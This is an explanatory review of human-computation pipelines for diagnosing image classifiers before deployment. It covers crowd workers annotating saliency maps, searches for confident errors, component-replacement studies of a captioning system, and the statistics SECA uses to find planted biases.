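# Human-computation pipelines for diagnosing machine learning models before deployment, compared with automated debugging tools

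## Why examine a model's reasons before release, and why hire people to do it?

Human computation means using people as steps in a program. A human-computation pipeline for model diagnosis checks a trained machine learning model by sending small questions to hired people and combining their answers. Most of these pipelines check image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The workers describe what the model should rely on when it picks a class and what it seems to rely on. Where the two descriptions differ, the developer has a fault to investigate before anyone uses the model.

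*What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022), which presents a pipeline called Scalpel-HS, describes a model for recognising indoor scenes that labelled a photograph of a kitchen "conference room". To find out why, the researchers used a saliency map, which marks the pixels estimated to have mattered most for a model's prediction. The marked pixels lay on a chair and the ceiling. The model had missed the microwave, oven, counter and sink.

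Each of these things is a concept, something a person can name in an image. A mechanism is a set of concepts together with the class they lead to. An expected mechanism is one that people say the model should use, such as "oven and sink, therefore kitchen." A learned mechanism is one that the model appears to use, judging from its saliency maps, such as "chair and ceiling, therefore conference room." Sharifi Noorian and colleagues remark that the chair and ceiling only partly explain the error. A developer who also knows that the model overlooked the oven and sink can search for other kitchens that it will get wrong in the same way.

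### What a test score leaves out

Developers usually judge an image classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, the labelled pictures set aside during training. The kitchen photograph would count as one error, with no indication of its cause. Correct answers are a bigger worry. Conference rooms do have chairs and ceilings, so a model that relies on those features labels them correctly for poor reasons, and each correct answer raises its score.

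Suppose a developer trains a model to recognize kitchens using pictures from property advertisements, and 95 of every 100 kitchens happen to show no chairs. A model that calls a room a kitchen whenever it has no chairs will correctly label about 95% of the kitchens in training. It will do about as well on the held-out kitchens, because they come from the same advertisements. If people then use the model on photographs of their own homes, where 40 of every 100 kitchens have a chair in view, it will correctly label only 60% of the kitchens. The original test did not reveal this weakness. The absence of chairs was a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

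The model is often confident in such cases, so a developer can't rely on low confidence to pick out the pictures that a person should check. An input on which the model is wrong and highly confident is called an unknown unknown, and the kitchen photograph was one. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) traces these errors to a mismatch between the training data and the cases the model is later used on. To detect them, someone outside the model has to supply the right answer.

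Before release, developers have no pictures from real use on which to test a model. Balayn (2023), in *On developers' practices for hazard diagnosis in machine learning systems*, counts this among the most urgent problems developers face, and proposes that they judge the mechanisms behind a model's predictions as well as the predictions themselves. A single wrong mechanism can affect many predictions, and a person can spot it in the test pictures even if the model's predictions for them were all correct. Developers can therefore learn of errors before they happen. Balayn adds that a model may rely on something offensive or illegal to use, which is a fault even if accuracy never drops.

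All this depends on the premise that a model whose mechanisms match human expectations will make fewer mistakes on new data. In *A System for Model Diagnosis centered around Human Computation*, Nawar (2023) calls this an assumption, which seems right. It is plausible, and the invented kitchens show how it could be true, but it needs separate evidence.

The problem extends beyond the image classifiers of a few years ago. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) recounts that early systems for answering questions about pictures replied "yes" to most yes/no questions because doing so scored well on the training set. Newer models that combine vision and language still take shortcuts. *GridVQA-X* (2026) reports that they often rely on an image's background, or link a single noun or colour to a likely answer, instead of using the spatial relations in the question. According to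 *MVI-Bench* (2025), tests of these models check whether an answer is correct but not whether it is based on the right part of the picture. In text-only models, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) links spurious correlations in the training text to confident false statements that standard detectors miss and that persist in larger models.

### How developers decide that a model is ready

One might expect a careful developer to catch such faults without a special pipeline. For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 companies and public organisations to find out what developers do. All had at least three years of experience in industry or the public sector. Four had built computer vision models only a few times, seven had been building them for less than four years, and seven for longer.

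Each interview lasted about an hour and used one scenario. A company wants to help blind people understand the rooms they are in. An intern, who has since left, trained a model on pictures from a Google search to tell apart bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms. Participants had to say whether the company could deploy the model or should improve it first. They saw the model's test accuracy, some example pictures with its predictions, and a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often the model mistakes one class for another. They described aloud what they would do and why.

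The researchers had planted faults in this material. The training pictures were bright, professional shots of fancy rooms, while the model would be used on pictures that blind people took at home with ordinary cameras. The planted biases included televisions that appeared in every living room and in no other class. The only example kitchen with stools was the one the model got wrong.

Most participants started with the model's wrong predictions, especially in the classes it confused most often. They did not agree on what made a model "ready". One wanted accuracy above 95% because the users were blind and safety came first. Another would have compared the model with existing ones, and a third with how often people disagree about the same pictures. Several would have left the decision to the client or a subject specialist. Many weighed one kind of failure against another, but nobody could say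 precisely how. One participant said that once a model reaches 99.9% accuracy, "I don't look at the saliency maps anymore."

The problems they overlooked are more informative. Only two participants, both very experienced, worried about natural changes in the pictures, such as poorer light, and six raised unknown unknowns. Three quarters of those with medium or high experience discussed searching for hidden faults only after the interviewer prompted them. Seventeen of the 18 discussed the model's features at some point, so the idea that a model can be right for bad reasons was not new to the group. But several treated checking for this as a second step, after the visible errors, and some did not know or did not recall that it could happen.

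A few argued for never taking that step. If the model does well on new pictures that represent real use, they said, it does no harm that it relies on things a person would find irrelevant. This is reasonable, and testing on such pictures may well be enough where they exist. Balayn and colleagues answer that contracts or privacy rules can make them impossible to collect. In the story of the blind users, nobody had taken such pictures yet.

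These practitioners hardly used the many tools that researchers have published for finding faults in models. The only explanation method in general use was the saliency map, although one participant also mentioned t-SNE, a technique for plotting similar images close together. They used saliency maps to look for suspicious objects behind an error, to judge from the overall shape of the marked area whether the model had learned anything sensible, to run a last check on a few random pictures, or to reassure a client. After guessing the cause of an error, most changed something and retrained the model to see if it improved. Only three tested the guess directly, for example by masking part of an image and watching how the prediction changed.

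The study cannot show how common these habits are in the industry, because it had only eighteen participants, whom the researchers found through their own network, online searches and referrals. The participants had a hypothetical model, no code and no deadline. Another limitation is that two of the study's four authors, Yang and Bozzon, also co-wrote the Scalpel-HS paper, and the planted faults were of the kind that such pipelines look for. Still, the brief strongly hinted that the training pictures differed from the real ones, and most participants missed the hint. They seem unlikely to have been more thorough with a real model and a release date.

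### Who makes the judgement

Developers who do want to go beyond the test score can choose among tools that differ in who turns the output into a verdict.

Some tools report errors automatically. They run the model on a benchmark, compare its outputs with prewritten rules, or monitor training for numerical problems. The developer gets a finding without having to interpret anything, but Nawar complains that the finding seldom includes the reason for the error.

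Explanation tools such as saliency maps give evidence about why a model made a prediction, but developers have to interpret that evidence themselves. For each image, someone has to open the map, recognise the marked patch as, say, a chair, and decide whether a chair should count towards the label "conference room".

In a human-computation pipeline, a program hires workers to make the judgements it cannot. Nawar built one called ARCH. The developer supplies pictures with their saliency maps, picks the classes to examine and sets an agreement threshold, the share of workers who must give the same answer before the program accepts it. The program then generates the tasks, sends them out, repeats a question while the workers still disagree (up to a maximum number of workers) and compiles a report. For the developer, this is much like using an automatic tool, except that the workers must be paid.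 Nawar describes the session as running fully automatically, which is true of the coordination, but people still decide what is in each picture and what the saliency map has marked.

The people may be crowd workers, who do short tasks through an online platform and have no special training in the subject, or expert workers, hired for their knowledge of it, such as radiologists for X-ray images. Nushi (2016) notes in *Quality Control and Optimization for Hybrid Crowd-Machine Learning Systems* that human computation was traditionally used to provide training data and feedback to learning algorithms. A diagnostic pipeline uses the same labour to examine a model that has already been trained.

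Two obstacles prevent a program from doing this work without people. Nawar calls one the knowledge representation gap, meaning that a model stores what it has learned as a large collection of unlabelled numbers. Balayn gives the example of a model that separates ambulances from vans. A developer would want to know whether the model relies on the red cross and the flashing lights, or on the blue sky behind them. A saliency map only colours pixels, one picture at a time. Other methods automatically gather similar-looking patches from many pictures, but a person still has to say what the patches depict. Once workers have labelled the marked areas of a few hundred pictures with terms such as "cross sign" or "sky", an ordinary program can count how often each concept, alone or in combination, occurs with the prediction "ambulance", and the developer can ask the question in words.

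The other obstacle is that nobody has written down what the model ought to rely on. Nawar calls this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The training data contain a picture and the label "kitchen", but no note that an oven helps identify one. Listing such features is harder than it looks. One practitioner whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed expected the bath to stand out in a bathroom and the table in a dining room, then objected that a kitchen can have a table too. Another pointed out that people in different cultures distinguish kitchens from dining rooms differently. With medical images, the developer may not know which features belong on the list. The practitioners relied on specialists when they could, but Balayn and colleagues report that reaching them was one of the main problems.

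A developer with five kinds of room and a few dozen pictures could probably do both jobs in an afternoon. Hiring is much easier to justify when there are thousands of pictures or the developer has never studied the subject. But workers make mistakes, and Nawar expects even knowledgeable ones to leave things out when asked to list the concepts that belong to a class. If no worker mentions an oven, it will be missing from the expected mechanisms, and the program has no independent list to check them against.

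## Which parts of a diagnosis can be given to people?

More than a decade before Nawar built ARCH, researchers were hiring crowd workers to look for faults in machine learning systems. The workers' tasks varied by project but did not include describing saliency maps. They stood in for part of a system, tried to fool it, labelled inputs that a search program had picked, recorded what was in the pictures the system failed on, or corrected its training data.

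### Standing in for a component

Many AI systems are chains of separately built components, and any of them can cause a bad result. Parikh and Zitnick (2011), in *Human-Debugging of Machines*, proposed finding the weak component by having people do one component's job, using the same input, while the machine does the rest. If the final result improves a lot, that component was limiting the system's performance.

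In one study, crowd workers replaced different combinations of components in a program that finds people in photographs. One component labelled small patches of the image as head, torso, arm, hand, leg or foot. Another judged whether the parts were arranged like a body, and a third used context and removed duplicate detections. On difficult pictures, the component that recognised body parts was the weakest. Having people judge the arrangement made no consistent difference.

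It is hard to give people the same input as the machine. If a component receives only the texture of an image, a worker who sees a grey photograph has too much information, because the worker also recognises the objects. For an earlier experiment, Parikh and Zitnick therefore drew the machine's numbers as abstract patterns. On one task, people scored 34% when they saw the numbers as coloured bars and 50% when they saw them as a heat map, so a low human score may reflect a bad drawing.

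In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to a system that writes captions for photographs. Its three components pass words to each other, so numbers rarely need to be drawn for people to understand them. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture and scores each one. A language model turns the words into 500 candidate captions without access to the picture. A reranker then picks the caption that fits the picture best.

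One caption mentioned a blender that was not there. The detector had given "blender" a score of only 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. Nobody could say from this alone which component to repair. The researchers' answer was a loop of four steps:

1. Workers rate the captions that the system produces now.
2. Workers correct the output of one component.
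3. The program puts the corrected output back and runs the rest of the system.
4. Workers rate the new captions.

To test several corrections together, the program repeats the second and third steps for each component in order, because each correction changes the next component's input.

The corrections imitated improvements that an engineer might make. For the detector, workers added objects and activities to the word list or removed them. For the language model, workers marked captions that made no sense or read badly, and the program deleted those captions. Workers did not see the picture for this task, because the language model does not use it either. For the reranker, workers saw the picture with its ten best captions in random order and chose up to three. The program took the most popular choice.

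The experiment used 1,000 photographs. Workers scored each caption from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most of them gave it a 4 or 5.

| Output that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Visual detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Visual detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
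| Caption reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. Nushi and colleagues found that a better reranker would help more. (They report gains of 18%, 3% and 27% for the detector, language model and reranker, which are relative to the starting 57.8%.)

Correcting the activities made the captions very slightly worse overall, and some individual corrections made a caption much worse. In one picture, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. With the list corrected, the system should have described a teddy bear wearing glasses, but the language model gave that description a low probability and produced a caption about a person. A developer who improved only the detector would have discovered this only after spending engineering time on it. The crowd tasks for all three components cost at most $1,850, of which $900 went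 to the language model, where corrections helped least.

The reranker leads, but people who take it over are almost guaranteed a good score. It is the last component, so they choose the final caption, and people from the same platform then rate that choice. The 73.6% is therefore best read as a ceiling on what an engineer could gain by improving the reranker alone. Even this ceiling is limited by the earlier components, because for 19.2% of the pictures, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten.

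The method shows where to spend effort, and the corrections give some hints about what to change. For instance, workers removed many more objects than they added, so the detector's main fault was reporting objects that were not there. But the method needs a system with separate components whose outputs people can read. An image classifier that goes straight from pixels to "kitchen" has no intermediate outputs for a worker to correct.

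### Trying to fool the model

People can also attack a system without knowing anything about its components. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) studied a classifier that flags web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech. Suppose the classifier is right about 95% of the pages that contain it and 95% of those that don't. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 would contain hate speech, and the classifier would miss one. Someone checking its decisions at random would have to read about 20,000 pages to find that one, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged.

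The usual shortcut is to check the pages about which the classifier is least confident. This finds more errors, but steers the checker away from unknown unknowns, which are errors the classifier makes with high confidence. So the researchers paid crowd workers to find pages that the classifier got wrong.

The researchers needed several attempts to get the game right. The first version paid one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each one that the classifier misclassified. Trusted judges decided what each page contained, which took minutes or hours, and until then players didn't know how they were doing. When the researchers began showing the classifier's answer immediately, players sent in harmless pages that it had flagged, which were easy to find and of little interest. Some submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong about them. The researchers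 then made finding missed hate speech and finding false alarms separate tasks, which let them reject irrelevant pages quickly. They also made the bonus larger the more confident the classifier was in its wrong answer.

With the final design, the classifier mislabeled 27% of the pages that players submitted. When the researchers instead sampled pages evenly across the range of confidence scores, it mislabeled only 9%. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors that players found were pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence.

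The errors the players found also had something in common, since a new classifier trained on some of them did well on the rest. It did badly on the errors found by sampling, so the two methods were finding different faults.

The comparison probably overstates the players' success a little, because they saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, and their failed attempts may not have been counted. The game also cannot measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use, since players look for the worst cases. It does give a developer examples of serious errors that routine checks would miss.

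Web pages suit this game because anyone can search for them. A photograph that fits a specific request is harder to find or make. In 2021 Google invited the public to look for confident errors among existing photographs in a collection called Open Images, according to Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021).

### Labelling what a search program picks

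If the developer already has many unlabelled inputs, a program can search them, and people need only supply the correct labels. Researchers call such a source of labels an oracle. Each label costs money, so the program has to choose carefully which inputs people label.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues designed a search of this kind in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. The developer picks a class for which false positives are harmful, say "cat", and collects every input that the model has labeled as a cat with high confidence. The program sorts these inputs into groups with similar features and confidence scores, then chooses which group to take the next input from. This choice is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler wants to play the slot machine with the best payout but has to spend some coins finding out which one it is.

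The program starts by buying one label from each group. After that it gives every group a score and picks an input at random from the group with the highest. Leaving out one refinement, the score is

average reward so far + √(2 ln *n* / *n*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of labels bought in total and *n*ᵢ the number bought from this group. In the image experiment a label earned 1 if it exposed an error and 0 if it did not, minus 0.2 for its cost. The square root is a bonus for groups that the program knows little about.

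Suppose the program has bought 22 labels and found 7 errors among 10 white dogs, 1 among 10 white cats and 1 among 2 brown dogs. Their scores are about 1.29, 0.69 and 2.06, so the next label goes to the brown dogs, even though the white dogs have a higher error rate. If the next three brown dogs are not errors, their group's score falls to about 1.13 and the program returns to the white dogs. The search uses up each group as it goes, so the refinement gives old results less weight as the group shrinks.

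To test the search, the researchers trained a model on black dogs and non-black cats. As they expected, the model confidently labelled dogs of other colours as cats. The search used many labels on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and few on white cats. On these images, its choices were closer to the best possible sequence than those made by picking at random or by checking the least confident predictions. Its scoring rule also beat the standard alternatives on three of the four datasets, but a standard rule was slightly better on the fourth, Amazon reviews.

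The method depends on errors clustering. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the program can do no better than random guessing if errors are scattered evenly or if the recorded features do not separate the bad cases from the good ones. They used each dataset's true labels as the oracle, so the experiment did not test how workers' mistakes would affect the search. They also counted any prediction above 0.65 as confident, which is a low threshold when there are only two classes.

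A search that goes where errors are plentiful may also keep finding the same one. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, reran it on cats and dogs, and most of its first five finds were tabby cats near a cage. Their own search values a set of errors by how much of the pile it helps to explain:

value = sum, over all inputs in the pile, of (model's confidence × similarity to the nearest error found)

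A second error on a tabby near a cage adds almost nothing to this sum, while the first error in a new region adds a lot. By this measure the new search did 24% to 46% better than the old one on four datasets, as expected, since the old search wasn't designed to maximise it. The argument for the new measure is that a developer learns more from five different faults than from five copies of one, which seems right if the goal is to understand the model.

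*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) gives workers more to do. Its program looks for simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, such as "a review that contains 'best' and does not contain 'bad' is positive". A worker sees a rule and a text that fits it. If the model has mislabelled the text, the worker reports an error. Otherwise, the worker tries to rewrite the text so that its true label changes but the rule still holds, for example as "The best part was leaving".

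On film reviews, food reviews and text messages, this method found errors more efficiently than Lakkaraju's search, with gains of 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% after costs. Vandenhof and Law also used a bandit algorithm to choose which rule to show next, but choosing at random worked about as well. The rules helped greatly on two datasets but not on the film reviews, where they were a poor guide to the model. So most of the gain seems to have come from letting people write new examples, which is easy with text and much harder with photographs.

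*Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Han, Dong and Demartini, 2021) describes a way to find confident predictions about photographs that may be wrong. For each confident prediction, a program ranks the other photographs by similarity twice, once using the model's internal features and once using people's written descriptions. The predictions where the two rankings disagree most are suspect. In one example, a model that had learned only zebras, birds and trains called an aeroplane a bird with a confidence of 0.999. The aeroplane resembled birds in the model's features, but people's descriptions would place it with other aeroplanes.

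Their program adds the 100 most suspect pictures to the training set with labels drawn from the descriptions, retrains the model and starts again. The test used six classes, three of which were missing from the original training set. Accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.83 by the fifth round when the program added only pictures from the missing classes. A developer would seldom know which classes were missing, and without that knowledge the program took ten rounds to reach 0.82. It still found more unknown unknowns than either earlier search, although Bansal and Weld's search led to a better retrained model when no more than about 500 pictures were added.

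That comparison counted only the pictures each method selected, but Han and colleagues' method also requires descriptions of the pictures it does not select. They paid nothing for these because they used captions that five people per picture had already written for another purpose. A developer with a new collection would have to pay for the descriptions.

### Recording what the failures have in common

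A developer who has a list of errors, however varied, still has to work out what links them. In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) presented Pandora, a set of tools that does part of this work. They studied the same captioning system again, using the 1,000 photographs, ratings and corrections from the earlier study.

Pandora first groups the photographs by the objects in them. For each group it trains a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that ends in a prediction of whether people will find the caption satisfactory. The questions can draw on workers' reports of what is really in the picture and how good each component's output was, and on the system's record of what it detected and how confident each component was. A developer can read the tree from top to bottom and open the photographs at the end of any branch.

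People were satisfied with 57.8% of the captions overall, but the rate varied widely between groups of pictures. It was 80% for baseball, 59% for kitchens and 46% for a group showing men with phones, ties and hats. The 1,000 photographs were divided into 30 groups, an average of only about 33 each, so the percentages for individual groups are imprecise.

Comparing the workers' information with the system's also revealed false detections. When Pandora formed the baseball group from the detector's word lists instead of the workers', satisfaction dropped from 80% to 63%. The system described real baseball well but often detected baseball where there was none. The detector also reported a cat in 20% of the photographs, when only 3.8% contained one.

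The patterns in the trees could be quite specific. If the detector reported a kite in a baseball picture, the caption was usually wrong. In kitchen pictures, captions often failed when someone was standing. The tree showed this pattern, but a person had to explain it. When the researchers looked at those pictures, they found that people preferred captions about what the person was doing there, such as cooking.

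Trees that used the system's own information predicted failure about 78% of the time, against 75% for trees that used the workers' information. A developer who only wants to be warned of likely bad captions therefore doesn't need workers to describe new pictures, though people still have to rate the captions the trees learn from. Workers' descriptions are more useful for telling users what the system is bad at. A user can make sense of "it struggles with kitchens" but not of "it struggles when the detector reports a cat", especially when the detector is wrong.

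### Correcting the training data

A model sometimes fails because it learned from wrong labels. Scalpel-CD (Yang, Smirnova and colleagues, 2019) looks for such labels. A statistical model guesses the true label of each item from the items around it, crowd workers check a small selection, and the program copies their corrections to similar items. Scalpel-HS does a different job, despite the similar name.

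On three text datasets, this raised the accuracy of the labels by an average of 12.9 percentage points, with workers checking 2.8% of the items. Without the workers, the statistical model raised it by 9.1 points. People contributed most on a set of tweets about the deaths of politicians, where whole clusters of similar tweets had the same wrong label. The statistical model had high confidence in these labels, so giving workers the low-confidence items to check missed the errors, and choosing items at random worked better. Attenberg and his co-authors had found the same problem with hate speech.

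### From errors to reasons

The invented model that calls any room without chairs a kitchen illustrates what these methods can and cannot find. Its training labels were all correct, so Scalpel-CD would find nothing to fix. It has no separate components for a worker to replace. A player paid to fool it would probably find a kitchen with chairs, and a search program could then find others like it. With enough of these examples, Pandora might report that the model fails on kitchens with chairs.

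That would be a valuable warning, but it would not establish the cause. Kitchens with chairs also tend to have tables, and perhaps more floor space and more people. The model might be responding to any of these, and each calls for different new training pictures. In the experiment with cats and dogs, Lakkaraju and colleagues could be fairly sure that colour was the cause because they had removed the other colours themselves. A developer who found many mislabelled white chihuahuas would also have to consider the dogs' size, their ears and the sofas they were sitting on as possible causes.

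The model also gets some kitchens right for a poor reason, and a method that starts from errors misses all of them. Examining these cases requires workers' descriptions of saliency maps and of expected mechanisms, which Scalpel-HS and ARCH collect.

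## How do workers turn saliency maps into statements about a model?

*What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) presents SECA, a system in which people name the highlighted areas in a few hundred saliency maps and programs carry out the remaining steps. *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (Soilis, 2020) describes an earlier version and explains its statistics more fully.

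### From highlighted pixels to a table

SECA works in five steps. First, a program runs the model on a random sample of pictures and computes a saliency map for each prediction. It uses SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several slightly noisy copies of a picture to get a cleaner map.

Workers then describe the maps. In Soilis's design, they see the original picture beside a copy with the map laid over it, because the map's colours can hide those of the object underneath. They draw a box around each highlighted area, name its contents in one word and list attributes such as colour, length or texture. If the map highlights someone's short black hair, the worker types "hair" and adds "short" and "black".

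Workers are not told what the model predicted, and they type their own words instead of picking from a menu, so that the task does not steer their answers. The researchers also tried replacing the workers with a program that labelled the parts of each picture. It labelled an ambulance "bus" and a pedestrian "person", and had no labels for the stripes, lights or hair that might separate the classes.

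The third step cleans up the words that workers typed freely. A program corrects the spelling, represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects how people use it, and groups words whose numbers are close. It groups "belly" with "stomach", for example, and names each group after the word nearest its centre. The program does not use the pictures, so it grouped a lobster's "antenna" with computer-network equipment. To collect as many concepts as possible, SECA keeps every concept from workers who spent enough time on a picture, whereas ARCH requires workers to agree.

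In the fourth step, the program builds a table with a row for each picture, a column for each concept and a column for the model's prediction. A concept cell holds 1 if a worker named that concept in a highlighted area and 0 if nobody did. An orange cross on an ambulance puts a 1 in three columns, "cross", "orange" and "orange cross", so a developer can later check which of them is most closely associated with the label "ambulance".

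A zero in this table may mean that the picture has no cross or that it has one the map did not highlight. Readers therefore cannot tell from the table whether a model overlooked a visible oven or was never shown one, which are different faults.

### Scoring a concept

The fifth step tests each concept against the predictions. Suppose the model labelled 100 of the 200 pictures in the sample "shark" and gave the other 100 different labels. Suppose also that workers found water highlighted in 80 of the "shark" pictures and 20 of the others.

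| | Predicted "shark" | Predicted otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Water highlighted | 80 | 20 |
| Water not highlighted | 20 | 80 |

Half of the 200 pictures have highlighted water. If water had nothing to do with the prediction, each cell would hold about 50. The chi-square test measures how far the observed counts (*O*) are from these expected counts (*E*):

χ² = sum over all cells of (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

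Every cell differs from its expected count of 50 by 30 and contributes 900/50 = 18, so χ² is 72. SECA keeps a concept if chance alone would produce a χ² at least that large less than 5% of the time, which for a table of this size means a χ² above 3.84.

But χ² grows with the size of the sample. With 2,000 pictures in the same proportions it would be 720, although the association would be no stronger. SECA therefore converts it to Cramér's V:

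V = √( χ² / (*N* × min(*r* − 1, *c* − 1)) )

Here *N* is the number of pictures, *r* the number of predicted classes and *c* the number of values a concept can take. A concept is either highlighted or not, so *c* is 2 and the "min" term is always 1. For water, V = √(72/200) = 0.6. V is 0 when there is no association, and 1 when the maps highlight a concept in every picture of one class and in no others. V is SECA's main measure of typicality, the strength of the link between a concept and a class. It doesn't show which class the concept is linked to, so a developer also has to look at the counts.

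Cramér's V tends to be higher for common concepts. For example, a concept highlighted in only four pictures, all of sharks, has a χ² of about 4.1, which passes the significance test, but a V of only 0.14. Balayn and Soilis treat values below 0.2 as probable noise.

A cut-off like this is necessary because SECA runs so many tests. On one set of pedestrian photographs, Soilis counted 1,265 concepts and combinations to test, or 3,932 if absent concepts were included. With a 5% limit, about 60 of the smaller set and nearly 200 of the larger could pass by chance. With 300 pictures and two classes, a V of 0.2 corresponds to a χ² of 12, which occurs by chance about once in 2,000 tests. The cut-off is therefore much stricter than the 5% limit and removes most chance results, but it also removes any real shortcut that the model takes in only a few pictures out of a hundred.

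### Asking about combinations

A developer can combine existing columns into new ones. In a task with ambulances and moving vans, the maps often highlighted the side of the vehicle, which fits either class. The side was associated with "ambulance" when it appeared together with a coloured stripe, and with "moving van" when it appeared together with the chassis. SECA builds such AND columns for all pairs of concepts that passed the first test.

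It also builds NOT columns, which record that a concept was not highlighted. A NOT column adds no information on its own, since "hour" and "NOT hour" always have the same V, but it lets a developer express faults that involve something missing, which a map cannot show directly. For the invented model that calls any room without chairs a kitchen, "NOT chair" could turn out to be typical of "kitchen".

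Testing every combination of three or four concepts would take a great many columns. Association rules, a technique that supermarkets use to find products that people buy together, get around this. The program starts with single concepts that occur often and extends only those, since a combination can't be more common than its rarest part. It scores each rule by its lift:

lift = share of the class among pictures with the concepts / share of the class among all pictures

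In the invented example, the model labeled 80% of the pictures with highlighted water "shark", compared with 50% of all pictures, so the lift is 1.6. The concept that appeared in only four pictures, all labeled "shark", has a lift of 2, the highest possible here. Lift therefore overrates rare concepts, which is the opposite of V's weakness.

Soilis found this with pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. The combination of a tench's head and fingers occurred in 10% of the sample and had exactly the same lift as a tench's body, which occurred in 25%. When Soilis kept only rules that covered at least 20% of the pictures, nine of the top ten concepts were the same as in the V ranking.

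SECA can also train a decision tree on the table. For a model that predicted pedestrians' gender, the tree split first on whether long hair was highlighted, which matched the other methods' results. The lower splits were based on little data, since the table had 78 columns for only 300 pictures. One branch ended in a rule about roads based on just four pictures. Balayn and colleagues recommend using only the top few levels when data are scarce.

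### Tests with planted biases

Checking SECA's answers requires knowing what the model relies on, so the researchers trained models on pictures with planted biases and tested whether SECA found them.

The images were street-camera photographs of pedestrians, labelled male or female, with added text that gave away the label. In the last two versions, half of each group got one kind of text and half got the other.

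| Text on women's pictures | Text on men's pictures | Some of the concepts SECA found (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Date and time | Hour, minute (0.93) |
| White date | Yellow date | Yellow (0.94), white (0.83) |
| Date, or date, time and city | Date and time, or date and city | City AND NOT hour (0.46), city AND hour (0.45) |
| White date, or yellow date and time | Yellow date, or white date and time | Yellow hour (0.60), white minute (0.53) |

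The four models trained on the altered photographs had clearly learned to use the text. Soilis reports that each was right about 99% of the time, compared with 76% for a model trained on the original photographs.

SECA found all four biases. The lower scores in the last two rows are better than they look, because the city appears with a time on only half of the women's pictures and on none of the men's. With classes of equal size, that limits V to about 0.58 even if the maps and annotations are perfect.

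In the version with plain dates and times, the maps for women's pictures often missed the date and highlighted the empty spot where the men's pictures had the time. Both groups had a date, so the model only needed to check whether a time was there. A worker looking at one of these maps would have reported a patch of pavement. The explanation came from the table, where "NOT hour" went with "female". (The paper's discussion links hours and minutes to women, but its own set-up put them on the men's pictures.)

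The researchers annotated all of these maps themselves instead of using crowd workers, so that differences between workers wouldn't confuse the results. Soilis adds that one person annotated each dataset, after the two annotators had agreed on what to name and which words to use. The annotators also knew which biases they had planted. The experiments therefore show that SECA's statistics can recover a bias from careful annotations, but not whether crowd workers would supply such annotations. The researchers tested crowd workers separately.

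The researchers next introduced a less conspicuous bias by keeping only men photographed from the front and women photographed from behind. For the model trained on these pictures, "hair" became the concept most typical of "female", with a V of 0.71, while "neck" (0.61) and "cheek" (0.48) went with "male". For the model trained on the full set, only the length of hair mattered, and "hair" alone was not significant. This is a good result because SECA's output changed as expected even though the bias consisted of ordinary parts of the picture.

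The fish and vehicle tasks are harder to judge. The fish task had three classes: lobsters, usually on plates; great white sharks, in the sea; and tench, held by anglers. The researchers took a model trained to recognise 1,000 classes and trained it further on only these three, expecting it to rely more on the backgrounds. Afterwards, the typical concepts included grass (0.58), trees (0.47) and people's faces (0.65). But water and white plates had already scored 0.60 and 0.31 before the extra training, and rose only slightly, to 0.70 and 0.35, although Balayn and colleagues write that the background concepts were not relevant for the original model.

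For the vehicles, flashing lights (0.61) replaced stripes (0.50) at the top of the list after the extra training. The only obvious background concept was the road, at 0.32. These lists are plausible, but nobody knows how far the extra training pushed either model towards the background, so the lists can't confirm that SECA measured it correctly.

### The comparison with ACE

The researchers also compared SECA with ACE, an automatic method from 2019. ACE cuts images into patches, groups patches that the model represents similarly, and scores how much each group matters for a class. It outputs unnamed sets of ten patches.

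On the original pedestrian photographs, SECA returned long hair for women, and short hair, necks and ears for men. ACE returned patches of grey pavement, brown hair or background, and white shirts or background. For the fish model with extra training, SECA listed claws, water, grass and plates, while ACE listed only "white or light grey" and "white or beige". Balayn and colleagues conclude that SECA's concepts are more complete and easier to act on. A developer who learns that a model relies on grass can collect pictures without grass, but "white or beige" doesn't suggest which pictures to collect.

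However, the authors again had to put ACE's patches into words. In the paper, they kept a concept only if they could recognise it in at least five of the ten patches. Soilis's thesis required three. When no object recurred in a set, Soilis assumed that ACE had picked out a colour and recorded only the colour. In one set for "ambulance", six patches showed a black bumper and the others showed a shirt, a window, a road and the side of a vehicle, so the set was labelled "black bumper". Another set showed a different part in nearly every patch and was labelled "black". Under this rule, the annotators were likely to give a colour label to any set they could not make sense of, so part of the contrast between the two methods comes from the rule.

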